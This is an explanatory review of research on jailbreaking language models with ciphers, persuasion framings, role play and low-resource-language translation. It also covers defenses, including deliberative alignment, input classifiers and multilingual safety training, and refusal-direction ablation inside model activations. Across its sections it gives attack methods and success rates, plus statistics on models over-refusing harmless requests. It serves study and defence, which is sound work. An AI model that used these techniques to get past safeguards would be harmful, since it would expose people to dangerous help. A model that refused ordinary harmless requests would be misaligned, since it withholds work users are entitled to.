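| Version of the prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
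| Complete | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Without the instructions | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| Without any examples | – | – | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| With harmless examples instead | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The dashes mark cases where GPT-4 could hardly produce a valid reply. In ASCII, almost all of the effect disappears when the examples are harmless, so the encoding contributed little by itself. With harmless examples, Morse and Caesar still produced unsafe replies to 39.7% and 25.6% of the requests, compared with 1.0% for plain text under similar instructions. Those differences, of about 39 and 25 points, are the study's best evidence for mismatched generalisation, and they are much smaller than the headline rates.

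Yuan and colleagues proposed that SelfCipher works because its instructions activate a "secret cipher" inside language models. As evidence, they note that GPT-4 answered meaningless strings of symbols with similar strings under the SelfCipher prompt, but declined without it. However, a model can imitate how a string looks without either string having a meaning. A simpler explanation is that the instructions and the harmful examples together overrode the safety training, which would make SelfCipher a case of competing objectives. Neither part alone produced many unsafe answers (1.0% without the instructions, 3.0% without the examples). The rate also fell from 70.9% to 1.0% when the instructions named English instead of a code.

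With SelfCipher, Falcon-Chat gave unsafe replies to 70% of requests, the middle-sized Llama 2 to 24% and Claude 2 to 6%. The largest Llama 2 gave none, but it was tested through a public demonstration that may have added its own safety instructions.

Yuan and colleagues made up a cipher by assigning letters at random, and GPT-4 couldn't use it even with more than ten worked examples. In 2023, a cipher apparently had to be in the pretraining data to be useful to an attacker.

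### Twenty rewordings of the same requests

CipherChat changed several things at once. To isolate changes of form, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe instructions for *SORRY-Bench*, ten for each of 44 topics, and applied 20 "linguistic mutations" to each instruction: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English. They tested eight models on the mutated requests and used a small model, trained on human labels, to judge whether each response gave substantial help.

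For most of the models, the encodings lowered compliance. The table shows four of the eight.

| Model | Plain | ASCII | Caesar | Morse | Atbash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the falls in compliance to the models not understanding the encoded requests. The models often produced nonsense, which the scoring rules count as refusal. GPT-4o was the only one of the eight models to comply more often in any encoding, rising 12 points for ASCII and 16 for Caesar. This fits CipherChat, where an encoding was dangerous only in a model able to use it. However, the rises are much smaller than CipherChat's, and Xie and colleagues did not use an elaborate set of harmful examples with the encodings.

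GPT-4o's 30% rate on plain requests is high partly because of the choice of topics. The 44 topics include legal advice and advice on adult content, which many developers allow, so a developer could reasonably regard some of those answers as correct in any format.

The writing styles had smaller effects, but nearly every model can read them. Adding technical terms raised compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. The effect of role play ranged from a 4-point fall in Llama 3 8B to a 30-point rise in Mistral 7B. Phrasing the request as a question lowered compliance in six of the eight models, by as much as 13 points. Slang and uncommon dialects raised GPT-4o's compliance by 12 and 14 points but barely affected several other models. With 440 requests, changes of two or three points could be due to chance.

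Requests in slang or technical English are close to ordinary web text, and safety training presumably includes some of both. Yet such small changes in wording can move compliance by ten points or more, which suggests that refusal depends partly on the usual wording of harmful requests. Alternatively, specialist vocabulary may make a request look more like a legitimate professional question, in which case the rewriting has changed its content as well as its form.

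That objection applies more strongly to the persuasion techniques, which surround the request with arguments or claims about who is asking. They had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o, raising its compliance from 30% to between 82% and 95%. These prompts are in fluent English and need no decoding. They might therefore matter more than ciphers to anyone mainly worried about misuse, but they fall outside the definition of a transformation because they add new content.

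Genre and output format also affected refusals in 2023, though very unevenly. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 38% to 50% of their 32 harmful requests when they asked for an encyclopaedia article, while Claude v1.3 answered none. When they asked for a reply in JSON, a format for structured data, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 9% in one version of the attack. Each model answered 12%, or four requests, in an attack that used poems. The difference on encyclopaedia articles is much too large to be chance, and it suggests that the two companies had covered different formats in their safety training.

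### Teaching a model to reason about the request

If a model refuses because it recognises familiar wording, adding more ciphers to its safety data would protect it only against those ciphers. Wang, Qin and colleagues argue in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that the problem is how developers teach refusal. Standard refusal training pairs a harmful request with a short apology. In their experiments, this encouraged the model to rely on superficial shortcuts, which failed on attacks unlike the training examples.

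They also sampled several responses to each attack and kept the best one. Safety improved considerably as the number of samples rose. They infer that the model already knows enough to recognise the harm, but that refusal training doesn't make it use that knowledge reliably. Some of the improvement comes from selection itself, since picking the safest of many responses will raise the score of any model that refuses now and then. But if the model never recognised the harm, there would be no safe response to pick. The workshop version of the paper, by Wang et al., reports that training the model to reason about each request according to safety guidelines made it significantly better at resisting unfamiliar attacks.

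OpenAI had already adopted a method of this kind for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts together with the relevant text of its safety policies, and collects responses whose reasoning refers to those policies.
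3. It removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model has to learn the policies and recall them unaided.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policies scores the responses.

Older methods used written policies only to label good and bad responses, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. In this method, the model learns the rules directly and practises applying them. This could make a large difference for transformed inputs, because a rule about helping people evade the police doesn't depend on the request's alphabet.

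OpenAI illustrates the method with a rot-13 request to its o1 model. The request asks for help hiding a payment from the police, and accompanying instructions tell the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request into English, notes that the encoding is probably an attempt to evade the policy, and refuses. In this example, o1's ability to read rot-13 let it identify what was being asked. GPT-4 mostly couldn't read rot-13 in 2023, and Wei and colleagues had expected a successor that could read it to be more vulnerable.

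That is a single example chosen by the developer. The announcement also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but this is a general claim, not a refusal rate for ciphers. Its headline results compare o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of known attacks and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. OpenAI reports that o1 was better at refusing the attacks and refused fewer of the harmless prompts, so it wasn't just refusing more of everything.

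*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the results but notes that the test used attacks designed for models without this training. Attacks aimed at the chain of thought might work better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) still finds unsafe behaviour in models trained by this method, which it traces to the base model.

### Classifiers that check the input first

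A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and screen requests with a separate classifier. Wei and colleagues doubted that a weak classifier would work, because one that can't decode Base64 can't tell whether a Base64 message is harmful. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

By contrast, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes two small, openly available classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, that label each prompt safe or unsafe before the chat model receives it. The classifiers are explicitly meant to detect harmful requests despite disguises including encodings, format changes and role play. The training data start from a written set of 46 policies, divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes harmful prompts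 and harmless counterparts that share their topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, a question about how someone might commit arson is paired with one about how investigators recognise it. The pipeline then varies the prompts with fixed-rule transformations, attack-style framings and 46 languages.

The final set has 1,259,451 prompts: 35% are harmful, about 48% are harmless but close to a policy boundary, and the remaining 17% are everyday requests. Both the safe and the unsafe examples include multiple languages, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a foreign script as a warning sign. This risk is the training counterpart of the harm gap, because a classifier that sees a form only in harmful examples can score well by flagging the form.

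On average across seven public benchmarks, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers reviewed the misses and concluded that most came from labelling errors in the benchmarks, though they have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The benchmarks cover general moderation, toxic conversation and adversarial prompts, so the averages don't isolate performance on ciphers, and the classifier could still do poorly on a particular encoding.

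Such a small classifier could plausibly handle published ciphers, because it needs to learn only a fixed list of them and doesn't have to write a fluent reply. Wei and colleagues' objection still holds for ciphers outside the list. The classifier could flag any text it can't read, but then it would also block harmless text, including messages in languages it doesn't know.

### Ciphers invented for the occasion

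Handa and colleagues write in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that newer models' safety training probably includes common ciphers such as Base64, so attackers will turn to new ones. GPT-4 couldn't learn Yuan and colleagues' random alphabet in 2023, but models that reason well can follow the rules of a cipher they have never seen. Developers can't include every possible cipher in the training data.

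Handa and colleagues built CipherBench, which tests how accurately a model decodes harmless text, and compared the scores with how often their cipher attacks succeeded. Models that decoded better were also more vulnerable. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, attacks using a single invented cipher succeeded 60% of the time, and attacks that applied one cipher on top of another succeeded 72%.

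Part of that relationship is unavoidable, because a model can't answer a request it can't read. Among models that are equally willing to help, the better decoders will always look more vulnerable, as the formula used above for CipherChat also shows. To show that reasoning weakens a model's safety, rather than exposing an existing weakness, researchers would have to compare how often different models refuse the requests they have decoded.

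A second layer should make a request harder to read, or at least no easier. If so, the rise from 60% to 72% with layering means that gpt-oss-20b complied with a larger share of the requests it decoded. Under deliberative alignment, that share should not rise if the model always writes out the hidden request and then checks it against policy, as o1 did with rot-13, because the decoded sentence is the same however many layers covered it.

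The two findings can both be right. OpenAI's example uses a well-known cipher and a large model, while gpt-oss-20b is small and had to learn its ciphers from the prompt. None of the refusal or attack rates in these studies comes from a chat model released in 2026. Today's models are much better at multi-step reasoning than o1 or gpt-oss-20b, so they can presumably read a wider range of invented ciphers. They would then lose the protection that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 got from not understanding the ciphers, and whether they refuse would depend on whether they apply their safety training to the decoded text.

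## Do models still refuse in languages that their safety training barely covered?

In 2023, people could get GPT-4 to answer harmful requests it refused in English by translating them with Google Translate. Translation alone has mostly stopped working on the leading commercial models, but several open-weight models still refuse less often outside English. The remaining gap in refusals is hard to measure in languages that a model reads poorly.

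### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions from the public test set AdvBench, machine-translated them into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They sent each translated request without any added text, so a template can't explain the effect. They then translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand into answers, refusals and unclear replies, as Wei and colleagues had done. The last column below leaves out the unclear replies.

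| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as answered if any of the four low-resource languages worked. That gives the attacker four attempts, against one in English. If the four languages had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84, or 84%, so the extra attempts are enough to explain why 79% is higher than the rate for any single language. Zulu's 53% is the fairer comparison with English, and the gap is still very large.

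GPT-4 answered fewer requests in Hmong than in Zulu, which makes Hmong look safer, but it refused only 5% of the Hmong requests. In most of the other cases it didn't address the request, and often named the language or translated the text instead.

Encoding the same requests in Base64 worked only 0.2% of the time. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may already have added protection against Base64 attacks, in which case that protection didn't extend to Zulu.

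Deng and colleagues published similar findings the same month, using MultiJail, a set of about 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. They reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

### MultiJail on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and collected 81,900 responses. On average, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table gives the difference for each model, in percentage points. A positive number means the model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

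| Model | Difference | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 | Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 | EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 | Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 | | |

Lee and colleagues write that the difference between the two groups of languages was within one point of zero for all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. They also report that the overall difference of 2.3 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). That is hard to accept, because a difference that large would ordinarily be more than six standard errors with about 57,000 responses in the two groups. The gap is probably real but confined to a few models. The average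 difference for the ten models other than Mistral Large 3, EXAONE and Llama 3.1-8B is −0.2 points.

A near-zero difference means only that a model does about equally well or badly in both groups of languages, so the model may still be unsafe.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, checked the quality by translating them back into English, and kept the 47 that translated best. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). The differences between languages weren't statistically significant, but every model had its lowest rate in English, so there may be a small gap that 47 requests were too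 few to establish.

Marx and Dunaiski cite the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili in 2023 as a sign of progress, but this is probably the wrong comparison. Marx and Dunaiski sent only the translated requests, while Deng and colleagues ran MultiJail both that way and with a malicious instruction added. A rate of 83% is much more plausible with the instruction, since even GPT-4, which reads low-resource languages better, answered at most 53% of Yong and colleagues' plain requests in any one language. If the 83% does come from the version with the instruction, the fall since 2023 partly reflects a weaker attack.

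The same ambiguity affects the rerun, whose total works out to 630 responses per model in each language, or two for every MultiJail request. Lee and colleagues don't explain whether they sent each request twice or used both of the original versions, so their absolute rates are hard to compare with those from other studies. The differences between languages are less affected, because each model presumably got the same treatment in every language.

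### When a model can't read the language

Small models often give muddled replies in low-resource languages, so the result depends heavily on whether the tester counts refusals or harmful answers.

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. A Claude model sorted the replies, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, agreed with it on all 74 replies in a spot check. Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali requests to see how well the models could use the language.

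| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: helpful | Harmless Somali: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% | 4% |

Refusal rates were 40 to 93 points lower in Somali, but compliance rose by at most 12 points, and Aya-23-8B's compliance fell from 17% to 4%. Dahir reread the 30 replies classed as compliance and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. The models were therefore mostly useless in Somali, for both harmful and harmless requests. Gemma is the most worrying of the four, even though its refusal rate fell the least, because it was the only one that could write a usable answer.

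Aya-23-8B even refused more of the harmless Somali requests than of the harmful ones. The two sets aren't matched by topic, but a model that recognised harm in Somali would still be unlikely to produce that result. Dahir also points out that the English requests come from well-known test sets that may have been in the models' training data, while the Somali versions were almost certainly new. Some of the English refusals could therefore reflect familiarity with the test.

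Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, proposes a measure based entirely on refusals. For a language *L*, it is

1 − R_L / R_EN,

where R_L is the refusal rate in that language and R_EN is the refusal rate in English. A score of 0 means that no refusals were lost, and 1 means that all of them were. Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and found refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with around two million speakers. By the formula, Igala scores 1 − 0.35/0.90 = 0.61. The paper prints 0.55, which is simply 0.90 − 0.35, and its scores for the other three languages contain the same slip.

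The results are weak evidence, mainly because the requests differed in genre as well as language. The English ones were blunt, while the others put the same intent into role play, folklore or historical research. There were also only 14 requests per language, and Faruna counted refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", which would miss a refusal written in Igala.

### Safer in Yoruba, or just confused?

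In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent 400 harmful prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers, rather than an automated scorer, judged separately whether each reply was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. Their rates are based on about 120 replies per model in each language.

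| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba | Understood: Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
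| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, gave harmful replies to 25% of the Yoruba prompts and 60% of the English ones, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 68% of the English ones. If all its harmful replies came from prompts it understood, it was harmful in 89% of those cases in Yoruba (0.25/0.28) and 88% in English (0.60/0.68). By this estimate, incomprehension accounts for the whole difference. The assumption can't be exactly right, since Llama 3.1 8B has more harmful Yoruba replies than understood prompts, but it would have to be badly wrong for Aya 101 to be safer in Yoruba on the prompts it understood.

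GPT-4o mini has a real safety gap between English and Yoruba. Its refusal rate dropped from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 18% to 41%, even though it understood most of the Yoruba prompts. Its comprehension score was oddly lower in English than in Yoruba, perhaps because the annotators gave short refusals no credit for understanding. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B also show a convincing gap in Pidgin, where both gave harmful replies about twice as often as in English while understanding most of the prompts.

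Faruna's measure counts only refusals, but a model can also respond safely without refusing, for example by correcting a false claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English prompts and 55% of the Yoruba ones, for a score of 1 − 0.55/0.69 = 0.20, which means it lost a fifth of its refusals. Yet its harmful replies fell from 13% in English to 6% in Yoruba, and it understood Yoruba well.

### Weak translations and attacks written for English

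Poor translation can also make a model look safe. Marx and Dunaiski replayed machine translations of 55 recorded conversations in which people had led a model to a harmful answer over several turns. Native speakers then corrected each opening message and continued each conversation, adapting to the model's replies. The table gives the average share of conversations that ended in a harmful answer.

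| Language | Machine translation | Human tester | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% (no translation) | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that bad translation, not stronger safety training, had kept the isiXhosa and isiZulu rates low. They may be right about the machine-translated conversations, which produced more nonsense and unrelated replies in those two languages. But the gains from human testers are poor evidence for that conclusion. The English rate rose by 15.3 points, more than the rate in either isiXhosa or isiZulu, even though there was no translation to correct. In any language, a person who can react to the model's last reply has a large advantage over a fixed script. Testers' skill also varied widely, with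 individual isiZulu testers succeeding in 29% to 79% of conversations.

An attack can work less well after translation, even when the translation is good. The main test in Lee and colleagues' paper has 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, most of which use role play or other tricks. Testers had refined these prompts on American models, and native speakers translated them into Korean. Across 14 models, responses to the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower on a harm scale of 0 to 100 than responses to the originals.

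The researchers then removed the tricks and sent only the underlying request, in a sentence or two. The models answered 9.6% of these on average, and the difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points. Compliance and harm scores are different measures, but the contrast suggests that much of the apparent safety in Korean came from the tricks working less well outside English. Some of it also came from general caution, because several models refused more harmless requests in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as many.

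### Changing the language of only part of a request

A fully translated request changes the language of everything at once. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, instead split each request into what the model is to produce and what the content is about. In the harmless request "Write a summary of how glaciers form", the parts would be "Write a summary" and "how glaciers form". Translating one part at a time into Spanish gives:

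- Escribe un resumen of how glaciers form
- Write a summary of cómo se forman los glaciares

Both versions mean the same thing and have one part in Spanish, either the instruction or the harmful content. If refusal depended only on whether the prompt contained Spanish, a model should refuse both versions equally often. The researchers made such pairs from 190 harmful requests, in Spanish and in Chinese. The table gives the refusal rate with the instruction translated minus the rate with the harmful content translated, in percentage points.

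| Model | Refused, all English | Spanish difference | Chinese difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 | +2.6 |

Most of the differences are positive, meaning the models refused less often when the harmful part was the one translated. Only Mistral's Spanish result remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. As Gemini's refusals fell, its harmful answers rose from 3.7% with the instruction in Spanish to 9.6% with the harmful content in Spanish, so the missing refusals weren't all replaced by confused or harmless replies.

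Zhou and colleagues also checked whether Gemini could decode the requests. Among requests whose two parts it correctly restated in both versions, the differences were still 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. These differences could simply reflect the amount of foreign text in the prompt, since the harmful part is usually longer than the instruction. In Chinese, the harmful part averages 14 characters and the instruction 5. The same test would be especially informative in Zulu or Yoruba, but results from Spanish and Chinese, two of the best-covered languages in the world, can't predict what it would find there.

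### Safety training with translated templates

The obvious remedy is to add more languages to the safety training, but this data is hard to produce because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this problem by translating templates instead. A model replaces the words that make a request harmful with a labelled gap. For example, "How do I repair a bicycle?" could become "How do I repair a [vehicle]?". The model then translates the template and fills the gap in the new language, using harmful words for one set of prompts and harmless words for another. Other models check the results. The method turned 2,500 English requests into a validated set of 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

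GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the matched harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B had the same rate of unsafe answers but refused only 3.5% of the harmless versions. On a second, more adversarial set of requests, GPT-OSS-20B refused 45.1% of the harmless versions and Qwen3.5-27B refused 17.0%. These figures may overstate how often the models refuse harmless requests, because human raters agreed that only 65% of the harmless versions they checked were in fact harmless.

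The researchers first trained models to imitate refusals of the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones. They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows results for three of the chat models on a separate set of test requests, and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
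|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | After imitation | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | After pairs | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| | After imitation | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | After pairs | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| | After imitation | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | After pairs | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

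Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. All three models lost 7 to 16 points in maths. Neuwinger and colleagues think the general instruction data they mixed in may be the cause. Including the multilingual examples in the original post-training, with better general data, might avoid much of that loss.

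The test requests came from the same template method as the training data, which probably makes the results look better than they are. On OR-Bench, an independent set of supposedly harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although its rate on the template-based requests ended close to where it started. The OR-Bench increase is ambiguous, since the study's own judge classified about a fifth of OR-Bench as harmful.

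### Which models still have a gap

When Lee and colleagues sent models short, direct requests, the five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered an average of 4.5 percentage points fewer requests in Korean than in English. The five general-purpose open-weight models answered 6.0 points more in Korean. Korean has far more training text than Yoruba or Somali, so the open models' gap isn't limited to languages with so little.

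The 2023 claim therefore still holds for many open-weight models. It applies to Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.1-8B in MultiJail's low-resource languages, and to Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in Nigerian Pidgin. It also applies to Olmo and two Apertus models in nearly every language that Neuwinger and colleagues tested. It did not apply to Qwen3.5-27B in that study, so a developer can release an open model without such a gap.

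Among closed models, the best evidence of a refusal gap comes from GPT-4o mini in Yoruba, but OpenAI replaced that model long ago. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude 4.5 models showed almost no gap in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each of those languages has tens of millions of speakers, however, and a model may have seen far less Hmong, Guarani or Igala, which safety training is least likely to cover. Faruna tested Igala with only 14 requests to a single Gemini model, too few to settle the question.

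## Why would a model understand a request and still fail to refuse it?

Some models answer harmful requests more often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, even though they understand most of the Pidgin requests. Mismatched generalisation explains how training could produce this gap, but not what goes wrong inside the model. Researchers have studied this in open models, whose internal activity they can measure and change. In many languages, these models seem to detect that a request is harmful, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least training text, they may not detect the harm at all.

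### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, each list has several thousand numbers. Treating each number as a coordinate makes the activation a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

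To find a direction associated with harm, researchers record activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), scaled to length 1.

A new request with activation *h* gets the score *h · v*, which measures how far *h* lies along *v*. For example, in a model with only two numbers per token, if harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0) and *v* is (1, 0). A request with activation (4, 7) scores 4.

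Researchers can also change the activation while the model runs. Removing the direction sets the score to zero and leaves everything else unchanged, so (4, 7) becomes (0, 7). Adding 3 units of the direction instead changes (4, 7) to (7, 7).

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A direction with a threshold is one such probe. Researchers can also fit the weights to labelled examples.

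### Switching refusal on and off

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, but Arditi and colleagues caution that its meaning is unclear. In English, a chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

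*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 14 languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models much more compliant in the other languages too, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already answered 57% of harmful requests, removing the English direction raised that to 87%.

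A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on behaviour, so a single direction can evidently be enough to control refusal even though others are involved.

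Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested four open models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and found that what drives refusal also differs between models. Removing the refusal direction hardly changed OLMo-3-7B's moral judgements, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's from 75% to 60%. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B could change its decision after the prompt had ended. When Reblitz-Richardson started its reasoning with an analysis that pointed towards refusal, it refused all seven harmless requests. When the analysis pointed towards answering, it answered six of ten harmful requests.

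The Allen Institute publishes OLMo-3's intermediate versions, so Reblitz-Richardson could also check when each of the two components formed. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining. The refusal direction appeared in post-training and only faintly resembled anything in the earlier model (a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). If other models develop the same way, that would help explain mismatched generalisation.

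### Two explanations of the language gap

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer might not represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm but not act on it. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because representations of harmful and harmless requests formed distinct clusters in English but overlapped in other languages.

Their measurements only partly support this. On a standard measure of how cleanly two clusters separate, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to a compact cluster of harmful requests, but the measure still doesn't predict which language is unsafe.

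Probes offer a more direct test. If the model doesn't represent harm in that language, a probe shouldn't be able to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model represents harm but doesn't act on it, the probe should be able to separate them even where the model answers both.

### The case for a failure to act

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. They counted six languages as low-resource because each made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

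The researchers computed a single harm direction from ten high-resource languages. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and cut them below 15% in the other two models, so the direction matters for refusal. They then used it to score requests in the other languages and measured the probability that a random harmful request would score higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The probability was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including some where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

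However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In Khmer, they average 4 and 1. A probe with its threshold at 2.5 would separate the harmful Khmer requests from the harmless ones well, but the model would refuse few of the harmful ones.

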